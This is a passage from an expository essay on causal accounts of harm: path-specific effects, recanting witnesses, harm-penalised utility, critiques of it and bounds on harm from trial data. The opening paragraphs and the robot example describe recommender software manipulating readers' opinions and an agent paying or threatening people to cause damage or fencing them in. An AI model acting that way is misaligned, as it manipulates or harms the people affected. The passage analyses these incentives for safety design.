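Once the news site's software stopped counting the clicks it gained by changing readers' opinions, it chose the science article. But this protected readers only because the science article didn't change their opinions. As a commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out, if everything the software could show changed readers' opinions, the software would change them whatever it chose. Farquhar and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which the content that most interests people with a certain outlook also radicalises them. Software that counted only the clicks due to their present outlook would still select that content.

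The researchers who introduced control incentives agreed with Armstrong and Gorman that removing a control incentive doesn't rule out side effects, and they adopted the name "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because when the protected variable carries information about the agent's reward, the agent can learn to behave just as if it were deliberately manipulating that variable.

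Farquhar and colleagues compare a suitable variable to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political opinions may be like this, because such opinions already withstand pressure from many sides, but say that proving it for any variable is an open problem. Designers can at least measure how far the variable moves and, if necessary, limit the change directly, as *Constructive Alignment* proposes.

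### The recanting witness

Some path-specific questions can't be answered from data, even if researchers can run any experiment. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) explains why with a model of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. In the model, everything except the headaches affects survival directly. One question that can't be answered is how patients on AZT would fare if they took antibiotics only when they would have taken them without AZT.

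Pneumonia affects survival directly, a route the researchers keep, and through antibiotics, a route they cut. For the direct route, they need to know whether a patient has pneumonia with AZT, and for the route through antibiotics, whether the same patient would have had it without AZT. A variable in this position is called a recanting witness. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that it "changes the story" about whether the patient received the treatment. Headaches don't raise this problem, because they affect survival only through painkillers.

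A simplified example, without the headaches or any direct effect of AZT on survival, shows why experiments don't help. Everyone with pneumonia takes antibiotics, and pneumonia is fatal only without them. In trials, 20% of patients get pneumonia without AZT and 50% get it with AZT. These results fit at least two models, one in which AZT only adds cases of pneumonia and another in which it also prevents some.

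| Pneumonia without AZT | Pneumonia with AZT | Patients in 100 if AZT only adds cases | Patients in 100 if AZT also prevents cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 30 | 50 |
| No | No | 50 | 30 |

Every possible experiment gives the same results under both models. For example, if researchers withheld antibiotics from everybody, 20 in 100 patients would die without AZT and 50 in 100 with it, whichever model was correct. But the researchers are asking about patients who have pneumonia with AZT and get no antibiotics because they would not have had pneumonia without AZT. Either 30 or 50 in 100 patients would die for this reason, and no experiment can determine which.

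The 2012 paper shows that whenever a recanting witness is present, two models with the same graph can predict the same results for every experiment but have different path-specific effects. The same can happen with a group of variables that share hidden causes. This is worse than the problem with the two treatments, where a trial could at least measure the average effect, because with a recanting witness a trial can't measure even the average effect along the chosen routes.

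Avin and colleagues provide a simple check, which is to look for a variable that the action affects along kept arrows, and from which both a kept route and a cut route lead to the outcome. Such variables, called recanting witnesses, are common in practice. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) discusses a programme for unemployed people that may improve their mental health by helping them to find work. If the programme also makes people more confident, and confidence affects both their mental health and their chances of finding work, confidence is a recanting witness.

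Researchers who find a recanting witness can report a range, which is 30 to 50 deaths in the AZT example, or get a single figure by making an assumption that no experiment can test. The figure is 30 if AZT never prevents pneumonia, and 40 if getting pneumonia with AZT is independent of getting it without. In studies of "recanting twins", researchers replace the witness along one of the routes with a random draw from its distribution, which also gives 40 here. But this figure describes the effect of a random draw, not what would have happened to each patient.

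Another option is to change the question to avoid the conflict. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) holds the witness at the value it has under treatment, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) holds it at the value it has without treatment. Either way, the comparison leaves out every route through the witness. For AZT, that would mean ignoring deaths from pneumonia along with the antibiotics, so the result may not answer the doctor's question. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) objects that under the usual definition, observing one more variable can make an effect impossible to estimate. It proposes a definition that avoids this.

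Artificial agents face the same difficulty in tasks with more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't determine the effects their method needs in such tasks. Designers can still calculate these effects in a simulation by running it twice from the same background state. Outside a simulation, they have to approximate them.

### Answering for what other people do

The problem of the hired killer also arises for designers who want an agent to avoid doing damage. They can penalise the agent for damage that would not have happened if it had done nothing, but they have to decide whether to count damage that other people choose to do in response to its actions.

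Suppose a robot gets a reward of 6 for a task that requires knocking down somebody's wall, and the penalty for that damage is 10. If the robot knocks the wall down itself, it scores 6 − 10 = −4. If the penalty leaves out harm that happens through other people's choices, the robot can score 6 by using payment or threats to get someone else to knock the wall down.

If the penalty includes those choices, the robot scores −4 either way and leaves the wall alone. But penalizing an agent for everything people do in response to it also gives it a reason to restrict what they do. Suppose the robot's task is to open a park, again worth 6, and visitors will choose to do damage worth 10. Opening the park normally scores −4. Opening it with visitors kept behind fences prevents the damage and subtracts only 1, for a score of 5.

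Fencing people in is arguably a serious effect itself, but if the penalty for it were more than 6, the robot would do nothing. That would prevent the fences but also make the robot useless for any task that leaves people free to do damage.

The designers could instead count only the choices of people whom the robot has paid, threatened or deceived. The robot would then need to distinguish these cases from ordinary influence, but the graph has an arrow from the robot's action to the person's choice in both. For example, the robot might move a vase to the edge of a table, and a passer-by might decide to push it off. If the passer-by's decision doesn't count, the robot receives no penalty, even if it put the vase there to get it broken.

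## Choosing actions when harm counts for more than lost benefit

The designers of the robot had to decide how large a penalty to set for damaging a wall. Anyone who weighs an action's harm against its benefit faces a similar choice. Someone who maximises expected utility in effect weights harm and benefit equally, because only the difference between them matters. This agent would accept a treatment that kills ten more patients in a hundred if it also saves ten more.

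### Putting a price on harm

Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh,

where h is the harm compared with the baseline action and λ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion. Harm already lowers U, so the penalty comes on top of that loss. On average,

E[V] = EU(a₀) + E[b] − (1 + λ) × E[h],

where a₀ is the baseline action and b is the benefit. The agent therefore accepts another unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. If λ is 0, the agent maximises expected utility. If λ is 1, a harm counts twice as much as a benefit of the same size.

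With no treatment as the baseline, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, and not treating scores 0.5. A doctor with any aversion to harm therefore prefers Treatment 1. If Treatment 2 is the only drug available, the doctor gives it as long as λ is below 3.

An ordinary reward, which depends only on what the agent does and what happens, may produce the same behaviour at first but fail when the causal mechanisms change. Suppose designers deduct more for a death after Treatment 2 than for a death after Treatment 1. If the two drugs then swapped mechanisms, Treatment 1 would kill a fifth of patients and Treatment 2 would merely fail to help some. Both survival rates would still be 80%, so the reward would still favour Treatment 1, which is now the harmful drug. Richens and colleagues prove that every reward of this kind can fail after some such change, even if the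 agent retrains, provided that there are at least three actions and none is so attractive that its outcome doesn't matter. The harm-penalised utility never favours an action when another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. But to use it, the agent has to know that the mechanisms have changed, which it couldn't learn from survival rates alone.

Some engineers set a limit on harm instead of choosing λ. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) train simulated vehicles to do no more damage than a default policy such as braking would. A vehicle receives no penalty for a crash that braking would not have prevented. With ordinary safety limits, training would keep raising the penalty for such a crash even though the vehicle could not avoid it. In simulations of a rover on slippery ground and a lorry parking with a trailer, their method produced safer driving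 than earlier methods did. In medicine, a limit of zero would be very strict, because it would rule out Treatment 2 even when there was no other drug.

### An assistant with eighty dollars

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Suppose Alice invests $80, and her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment.

A standard way to model caution is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return. The table gives the resulting scores for two levels of risk aversion.

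| Risk aversion | Best multiple of the investment | Clever trade | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 125 (multiply by 2.5) | 90 | 80 |
| 0.004 | 62.5 (multiply by 1.25) | 70 | 80 |

The assistant doesn't rank the trade first at any level of risk aversion. Richens and colleagues find this paradoxical, since the trade always leaves Alice $10 better off than if the assistant had done nothing. The risk-averse assistant rejects the trade because it penalizes the trade for the original investment's variance, even though the trade adds none.

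A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The trade does no harm, so it scores 110 whatever the weight λ on harm. Multiplying the investment by 20 scores about 2,000 − 158λ, so the assistant makes the trade only if λ is above about 11.9. It never cancels, because cancelling has a lower expected return than the trade and does more harm.

At λ = 11.9, the assistant counts a dollar of harm almost thirteen times as much as a dollar of benefit. At any lower λ, it multiplies the investment by 20, although this gives Alice a 16% chance of a negative return. So a harm-averse agent can still take very large risks if the expected gain is large enough.

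The example also assumes that Alice was right to accept the risk of her original investment. If she misunderstood that risk, she might prefer an assistant that cancels the investment. An assistant that penalised the variance of the change it makes to her return, instead of penalising harm, would also make the trade, because that variance is zero for the trade. Both penalties lead to the trade because they compare her return with the baseline.

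### A dose chosen to limit harm

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, which combines five trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The trials measured symptoms on a scale of 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. For a daily dose of a milligrams, the improvement is

y = θ₁ × a + θ₂ × f(a) + ε,

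where f(a) is a curve that makes the benefit level off and then fall, and ε is noise. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary around 0.937 and −1.156, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10. The baseline is a dose of zero.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but an agent with λ = 100 would choose 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that a dose with 2% less effect than the most effective one has 90% less expected harm, and a dose with 0.2% less effect has half the expected harm.

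These percentages hide how small the harm is. From the published parameters, we can work out the amounts in points on the symptom scale.

| Daily dose | Expected improvement | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.4 | 0.005 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.3 | 0.001 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.2 | 0.0005 |

Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg to 16.3 mg avoids less than 0.005 points of harm and gives up about 0.2 points of improvement. That is worthwhile only for someone who counts harm about 45 times as much as benefit. Richens and colleagues think a large λ is appropriate in medicine, but the 90% figure alone doesn't show that the lower dose is better.

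These trials reported averages for groups of patients, so a model fitted to them can estimate how the average improvement changes with the dose, but not how a particular patient on 19.3 mg would have fared without the drug. In a meta-analysis, varying coefficients normally describe differences between trials, but the harm calculation treats them as differences between patients.

The calculation also assumes that each patient has the same noise ε at every dose, so the noise cancels out of the comparison. Suppose instead that a patient's noise on the drug is unrelated to their noise without it, and that its standard deviation is 10 points. The averages and the spread at each dose would be the same as when the noise is shared. But the expected harm would be about 2.07 points at 19.3 mg and 2.06 at 16.3 mg, so the lower dose would barely reduce it.

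A risk-averse agent would also choose a lower dose in the original model, because the variance rises with the dose. But if outcomes varied a lot among untreated patients and the drug made them more alike, the agent would favour a higher dose, which would do more harm.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that giving harm extra weight can lead to absurd choices. In their example, someone who has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun may switch to a seven-chamber gun. Each gun holds one bullet, so switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7, and anyone who wants to live should switch.

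Suppose that each gun has its own independent spin. There are then 42 equally likely combinations.

| Combinations out of 42 | Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Lives | Lives |
| 6 | Dies | Lives |
| 5 | Lives | Dies |
| 1 | Dies | Dies |

Gelman and Mikhaeil count being killed by the switch as −1 and being saved by it as 0.5. The expected value of switching is then 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. The harm-penalised utility leads to the same choice whenever λ is above 0.2, because the five deaths that switching causes in every 42 cases then outweigh the six it prevents.

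The result also depends on how the two spins are related. One random number could determine both in such a way that anyone the seven-chamber gun would kill would also die with the six-chamber gun. Switching to the seven-chamber gun would then harm nobody, and the player would switch whatever λ was. The chances of death would still be 1/6 and 1/7, and since nobody fires both guns, nobody could observe whether the spins were linked or independent. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which extends Pearl's approach to chancy events, treats the two outcomes as independent, as Gelman and Mikhaeil do.

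Gelman and Mikhaeil solve this by treating the outcome of each gun as a probability instead of a fact about the player. Switching raises everyone's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so nobody is worse off. Half of that increase is 1/84, which is positive, so the player should switch.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two antidotes for a snakebite that is otherwise fatal. One fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The survival rates are the same as with the two guns, but a doctor who switches from the first antidote to the second will kill the people whom only the first can save. In this case, they think it can make sense to give harm extra weight.

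The distinction is plausible, but the line is not always clear. In another of their examples, a company will lose either every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 or every customer whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, as with the snakebite, but nothing relevant distinguishes the customers, so Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat the outcome as random. On their view, the right choice depends on why someone wants to give harm extra weight.

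Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the original calculation. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or demand cash bail. In their example, 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it under bail. Bail would prevent some rearrests but cause others. They argue that the judge may reasonably prefer release because harm from state coercion deserves extra weight. They think the recommendation seems absurd in roulette only because the utility function behind it doesn't suit a player who simply wants to survive.

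However, the judge doesn't need to consider what would have happened to each defendant. An ordinary utility that subtracts a fixed amount for demanding bail also favours release if that amount is more than 1/42. Koch and colleagues mention such a utility themselves. The bail case therefore shows that choosing the option with the worse average outcome can be reasonable, but not that the reason has to be counterfactual.

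They have a stronger objection to using probabilities, which is that there is more than one way to do it. Let p₀ be the chance of survival with the six-chamber gun and p₁ the chance with the seven-chamber gun. Here are two formulas for the value of switching:

- 0.5 if p₁ is greater than p₀, −1 if it is smaller, and 0 if they are equal
- 0.5 × (1 − p₀) × p₁ − p₀ × (1 − p₁)

The two formulas agree when each gun makes survival either certain or impossible. But when the survival probabilities are 5/6 and 6/7, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives −1/21. The original utilities for life and death don't determine which formula to use.

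With the first formula, the extra weight on harm also doesn't affect the choice, because the player takes the gun with the better chance of survival. Gelman and Mikhaeil would presumably welcome this for roulette, since they want harm to have extra weight only where people differ from one another.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The outcomes have utilities from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

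| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, depending on which patients would have died untreated, and harm the rest. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. Doctors who follow the rule would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics,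 and then back to no treatment.

Preferences like these are intransitive. Someone who has them may be open to a money pump, a series of trades in which they willingly pay a small fee each time but end up with what they started with. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which can't produce a cycle. In their example, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, but they show that assigning the outcomes different utilities in the same order can rank strong antibiotics first or last.

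The cycle arises because the rule counts how many patients are better or worse off and ignores by how much. Escaping death counts the same as escaping side effects. When patients can only live or die, every gain and loss is the same size, and the rule ranks treatments in the same order as their survival rates.

The harm-penalised utility takes the size of each loss into account. With a fixed baseline, it gives every action a single score, so it can't produce a cycle. If the baseline is instead whichever treatment doctors use now, they switch only when expected utility rises by more than λ times the expected harm. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, so no series of switches can lead back to the original treatment. The same is true of the objective in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which is the average outcome minus a penalty for the proportion of people harmed.

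But if the baseline is the current treatment, harm-averse doctors may never switch. In the tuberculosis example, switching never raises expected utility and always harms someone, so they keep whichever option they started with. The roulette player similarly keeps the more dangerous gun because they started with it.

### Which outcomes the axioms cover

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that a utility that depends on what would have happened violates classical decision theory, which rests on axioms by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. There are four:

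- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, ranks p at least as high as r.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers p to q also prefers a gamble between p and r to a gamble with the same odds between q and r.
- **Continuity:** if q lies between p and r, some gambles between p and r are better than q and others are worse.

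Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't restrict what a prospect can contain. Koch and colleagues let each prospect include the action and what would have happened under every available action. The theorem then implies that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they rank prospects by the expected value of a counterfactual utility, which depends on both what happened and what would have happened under the other actions.

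Giving harm extra weight need not be incoherent, because someone who does so can satisfy all four axioms if the prospects include what would have happened otherwise. The axioms can fail if the prospects include only what did happen, because being shot dead when you would have died anyway then counts as the same outcome as being shot dead because you switched guns.

Koch and colleagues also state the further axiom that separates the two sides. Suppose that everyone in two cities takes a drug and survives. In one city everyone would have died without it, and in the other everyone would have lived. On the further axiom, a decision maker must be indifferent between giving the drug in the first city and giving it in the second, because the action and the actual outcomes are the same. Adding this axiom to the other four brings back ordinary expected utility. (A weaker version lets people care about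 what would have happened, but not about which outcomes go together in the same person.)

The theorem is demanding because it requires a decision maker to rank prospects that nobody can choose between. In the same example, a doctor can decide whether to give the drug, but not whether the patients would have survived without it. If we observe choices in only one population, we can't recover the whole utility function, because we can add to it any amount that depends only on the potential outcomes without changing any choice.

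### Two ways back to ordinary choices

In practice, people choose between treatments or bets, and an observer sees only which one they take. Koch and colleagues describe two ways, which they call projections, to derive such choices from preferences over the richer prospects.

In a **menu-dependent projection**, a person compares each option only with the others on offer at the time. Three bets show how this can produce a cycle. Each has three equally likely payoffs, independent of the payoffs of the other bets:

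- Bet a pays 2, 4 or 9.
- Bet b pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Bet c pays 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose someone choosing between two bets wants the one more likely to pay more. Bet a pays more than b with probability 5/9, b pays more than c with probability 5/9, and c pays more than a with probability 5/9.

Koch and colleagues reply that this isn't intransitive for the richer prospects. Taking a when the alternative is b is a different prospect from taking a when the alternative is c, so no prospect appears in more than one of the three choices. They analyse the tuberculosis example in the same way.

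But a trader could still exploit this person. Someone holding b would pay a small fee to exchange it for a, another to exchange a for c, and a third to exchange c for b. They would end up with b again and less money. Describing the prospects more finely explains why each choice is consistent with the axioms, but it doesn't prevent the loss. To avoid it, the person has to look ahead and treat the three trades as one decision.

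Koch and colleagues restate a result about rules for choosing between two options. If a rule treats both options alike, so that neither is the default, it can avoid cycles in every possible case only if it makes the same choices as expected utility. The result does not cover rules that treat the current option as a baseline, which is why the harm-penalised utility can avoid cycles and still differ from expected utility.

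In a **context-dependent projection**, a person scores each option against a fixed list of all the options, including any not currently on offer. Every option then has one score, so the rankings can't form a cycle. But the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody can choose. In one example from Koch and colleagues, a is worth the probability that bet c loses, and b is worth 0.5. So a ranks above b if c wins a quarter of the time, when a is worth 0.75, but below b if c wins three quarters of the time, when a is worth 0.25. They also show that the independence axiom can still fail for the bets themselves.

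The objection is therefore partly right. A person can give extra weight to harm without contradicting themselves, but they have to accept possible cycles in their preferences, a ranking that depends on unavailable options, or a default that they may be slow to leave. Being coherent also doesn't make it sensible to keep the six-chamber gun. Koch and colleagues think that statisticians shouldn't tell people which utility function to have, so they leave that choice to the player.

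### Regret

Regret theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, is a special case of the menu-dependent projection. It assumes that people feel regret when the option they rejected would have turned out better, and rejoice when it would have turned out worse. In David Bell's version, as Koch and colleagues present it, someone who gets y when the other option would have paid y′ has a utility of

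y + 1 − exp(−k × (y − y′)),

where k is a positive number. Because of the exponential, falling short of the alternative by some amount hurts more than beating it by the same amount pleases.

Counting harm for more than lost benefit helps to explain the Allais paradox. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If utility depends only on the money, and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $3,000 has more than 80% of the utility of $4,000, and the second implies that it has less.

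Bell's formula fits both choices if the bets are independent and k is at least 0.003. In the first choice, someone who gambles and loses knows they gave up a certain $3,000. In the second, either bet may lose when the other would have won, and missing $4,000 hurts more than missing $3,000.

Bell's version of regret, unlike the simple gap from the best available outcome, can lead to different choices from expected utility because it gives disproportionate weight to large gaps. The harm-penalised utility differs from expected utility because it gives extra weight to losses relative to a baseline.

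Regret theory can explain people's choices without showing that they should choose that way. A patient may reasonably want to avoid regret, but a doctor's wish to avoid regretting a decision isn't a good enough reason to let more patients die.

### Adding up harm across people

The simplest way to measure the harm a policy does to many people is to add up the expected harm to each. Beckers and colleagues point out that this assumes a unit of harm matters equally whoever suffers it. The sum also doesn't account for how the risk of harm is distributed. A policy that is certain to harm one person has the same total as a policy that gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm, but many people find the first policy worse because it singles out a victim.

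Adding up harm can still avoid a well-known problem with adding up utility, which can favor killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, to save five hospital patients with his organs. Beckers and colleagues set the default at everyone's current state of health, so killing Billy harms him, and leaving him alone harms nobody.

This works only if the patients' default is the death they are heading for. For the refugees whom the rebels were about to kill, the natural default was to be alive. If the same is true of the patients, leaving Billy alone harms five people under the definition, because killing him would have saved them. Even with doing nothing as the baseline, the harm-penalised utility rules out killing Billy only if λ is large enough. Killing him has utility 5 − (1 + λ), which is negative only if λ is above 4. If his organs could save ten people, λ would have to be above 9.

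Beckers and colleagues also consider multiplying each harm by a weight that may be higher or lower than its probability, instead of by the probability itself. They illustrate this with a manufacturer choosing a speed for its driverless cars. The chance of a fatal crash on a trip is one in a million at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of the limit. A safe trip is worth 1 at the higher speed and 0.9 at the lower speed, and a death is worth −1,000,000.

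With a default of 1, the definition gives the higher speed an expected harm of about 0.5, from the deaths that the lower speed would have prevented, and the lower speed an expected harm of about 0.1, from the delay. By this measure, the manufacturer should choose the lower speed. But in the example, most people prefer the higher speed even when they know the risks. If the manufacturer gives zero weight to a one-in-two-million chance, as people in effect do when they drive, the higher speed has an expected harm of zero and ranks first.

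This describes the preference, but a manufacturer has reason not to adopt it. Over two billion trips, the higher speed would cause about a thousand more deaths, however small the risk seemed on each trip. Beckers and colleagues mention a real case of people misjudging such risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

Weighting probabilities can also favor either spreading a risk or singling out one person. Suppose again that a thousand people each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 1. If we treat that chance as one in 500, the total is 2, and it seems better to single out one person who is sure to suffer a harm of 1. If we treat it as one in 2,000, the total is 0.5, and it seems better to spread the risk. To match the common dislike of singling people out, we would have to give small probabilities less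 weight, but the proposal by Heidari and colleagues, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, gives them more.

Beckers and colleagues use weighting to explain a puzzle from Norcross, in which three judgements form a cycle. Norcross claims that most people think one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches. They also think it is worse for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death than for one person to die. Yet they seem to think that five million headaches are worse than the same risk, since they would let five million people with headaches take that risk by driving to a pharmacy.

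Beckers and colleagues reply that the risk comes from driving in one case and from poisonous gas in the other. People give the familiar risk of driving too little weight and the frightening risk of gas too much, so they are judging two different situations, although each leads to five expected deaths. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may accept the risk of driving because they value being able to drive when they like. If so, that freedom could count as a benefit, with no need to change the probabilities. They leave policymakers to decide how far to follow people's actual judgements.

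Their other proposal penalizes policies that harm some groups disproportionately. The policymaker lists in advance the groups to protect, then adds up the harm to each person as before. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β, the policymaker adds a penalty α to the total.

Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The average harm is 0.01. If the victims come from all over the population, no large group is likely to be far above that average. If they all live in one neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average there is 0.5. With β at 0.1, the policymaker adds the penalty only in the second case. If α is large enough, the policymaker will choose any policy that harms no listed group disproportionately over one that does. If every policy harms one of the groups disproportionately, every policy gets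 the penalty and the choice depends only on the sums.

In this form, the penalty is the same whether a policy harms one listed group or ten, and whether it exceeds the threshold by a little or a lot. A penalty that grew with the number of groups and the size of the excess would avoid this.

Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include very small groups, even single people. The penalty would then apply to one premature death but not to headaches spread evenly over everyone, which could explain why the death seems worse than five million headaches. But Norcross claims that people would say the same of any number of headaches, and no fixed penalty can produce that result. If a headache counts as 0.001 units of harm and a death as 1,000 plus a penalty of 1,000,000, slightly more than a billion headaches are worse than the death.

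## Estimating harm from data

Weighing harm in a decision requires estimating it. The worked examples so far took their figures from a causal model, but in practice the evidence about a drug usually comes from a randomised trial, which measures how many patients survive with the drug and how many survive without it. The drug harms the patients who would die with it but survive without it. A trial cannot identify these patients because nobody is both treated and untreated.

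### What a trial leaves open

Let p₁ be the survival rate with the drug and p₀ the rate without it. Let B be the share of patients the drug saves and H the share it harms. A trial measures p₁ − p₀, which equals B − H, but does not give B or H separately.

It does set limits. Every harmed patient would survive without the drug and die with it, so H can be no larger than p₀ or 1 − p₁. It also can't be negative, or smaller than any fall in survival:

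max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ H ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so for either treatment H lies between 0 and 20% and B between 30% and 50%. The true value of H is 0 for Treatment 1 and 10% for Treatment 2. A larger trial would measure the survival rates more precisely, but the range for H would stay the same.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive bounds of this kind by treating the share of each type of person as an unknown and finding the largest and smallest values that fit the data. They show that nobody can improve the bounds without further data or assumptions. (Their formulas are for benefit, but swapping survival and death turns them into formulas for harm.)

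The range of possible values for the share of people harmed can be very wide. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) imagines a company testing two versions of a website, where half of the users shown each version click. The new version may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have led half of the users to click when they otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that data determine the share harmed only if, for almost every group of people with the same observed characteristics, the outcome under one of the two options is certain.

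We can learn even less from a trial about a single death. If a patient died after taking either drug, the trial results are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that they would have survived without it. In the causal models, this probability is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.5 for Treatment 2.

Trials are more informative about exposures that raise a risk. Suppose that 4% of workers exposed to a chemical develop a disease, compared with 1% of similar workers who were not exposed. At least three quarters of the exposed workers who fell ill would have stayed well without the chemical. The general lower bound on this share is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 4. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2. If the two groups are comparable, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability above 0.5 that an exposed person who fell ill would have stayed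 well without the exposure, but this probability may be above 0.5 even when the relative risk is lower.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

One common assumption, called monotonicity, is that the treatment never hurts anyone. B is then exactly 30% and H is 0. This assumption is useful for estimating benefit, but it can't help estimate harm because it sets harm to zero in advance. It holds for Treatment 1 but not for Treatment 2.

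Data can sometimes refute the assumption that a drug never hurts anyone. Tian and Pearl show that, under this assumption, the survival rate among people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug must lie between the trial's survival rates with and without it. If the trial rates were 80% with the drug and 50% without it, and 85% of the people who chose for themselves survived, some of them must have survived because they avoided the drug. A rate between 50% and 80% would not show that the drug was harmless.

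*Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the weaker assumption that patients who would survive without the drug are at least as likely as others to survive with it. This is often plausible, since good general health helps in both cases. H is then at most p₀ × (1 − p₁), which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% for either treatment. For Treatment 2, H is exactly 10%, because tolerance for the drug is unrelated to how severe the disease is. The assumption could fail if a strong immune response both clears the disease and causes the fatal reaction. If the reaction occurred only in mild cases, the drug would harm 20% of patients, not the 10% at most that the assumption implies.

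Knowing the mechanism can also help, even if researchers don't know every equation of the causal model. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a complete set of rules for determining which counterfactual probabilities follow from a causal diagram together with observational and experimental data. If researchers know that Treatment 1 can neither kill a patient nor make the disease worse, they can conclude that H is 0. If they know that Treatment 2 kills through a recognisable reaction, they can count the reactions, but they still have to find out how many of those patients would have recovered untreated.

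### Recording more about each patient

Researchers can also calculate the bounds separately for different kinds of patient and average the results. For example, the trial might include a severity test that is correct for 90% of mild cases and 90% of severe cases.

| Test result | Survive untreated | Survive with Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Survive with Treatment 2 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
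|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 96% | 0–4% | 80% | 10–20% |
| Severe | 10% | 64% | 0–10% | 80% | 0–10% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 0–7% | 80% | 5–15% |

The trial now proves that Treatment 2 harms at least 5% of patients, because those who test mild do worse with it on average. A perfect test would give the exact rates, 0 and 10%, because it would show for certain how each patient would do without treatment.

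Kallus applied this method to an experiment with unemployed people in France, where the outcome was finding work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public job counselling would have slightly raised the employment rate. Without data on participants' characteristics, Kallus could not rule out that the move would harm nobody. With those data, the lower bound on the share of people harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling.

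The method doesn't identify those people. It also can't prove harm if each group already receives the option that is better for it on average, because the lower bound is then zero.

Dividing people more finely narrows the range but leaves fewer people in each group. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation from combined experimental and observational data* (Deja, 2026) cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics, which have 32,768 possible combinations. Even with five million experimental and five million observational records, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both sets of records.

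Deja proposes sorting people into a few groups that preserve as much information as possible about how they came to be treated, which treatment they received and what happened to them. In simulations with 1,500 people, this achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing of the estimated range that the full set of characteristics allowed. Grouping people by overall similarity could fail completely when their most obvious differences were unrelated to the treatment. The results still need testing on real patients. In a breast-cancer study of 192 patients that Deja cites, grouping modestly narrowed the range for the share of patients in whom the treatment produced the outcome, from 0–23.7% to 0–16.8%.

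### Adding data on what people choose

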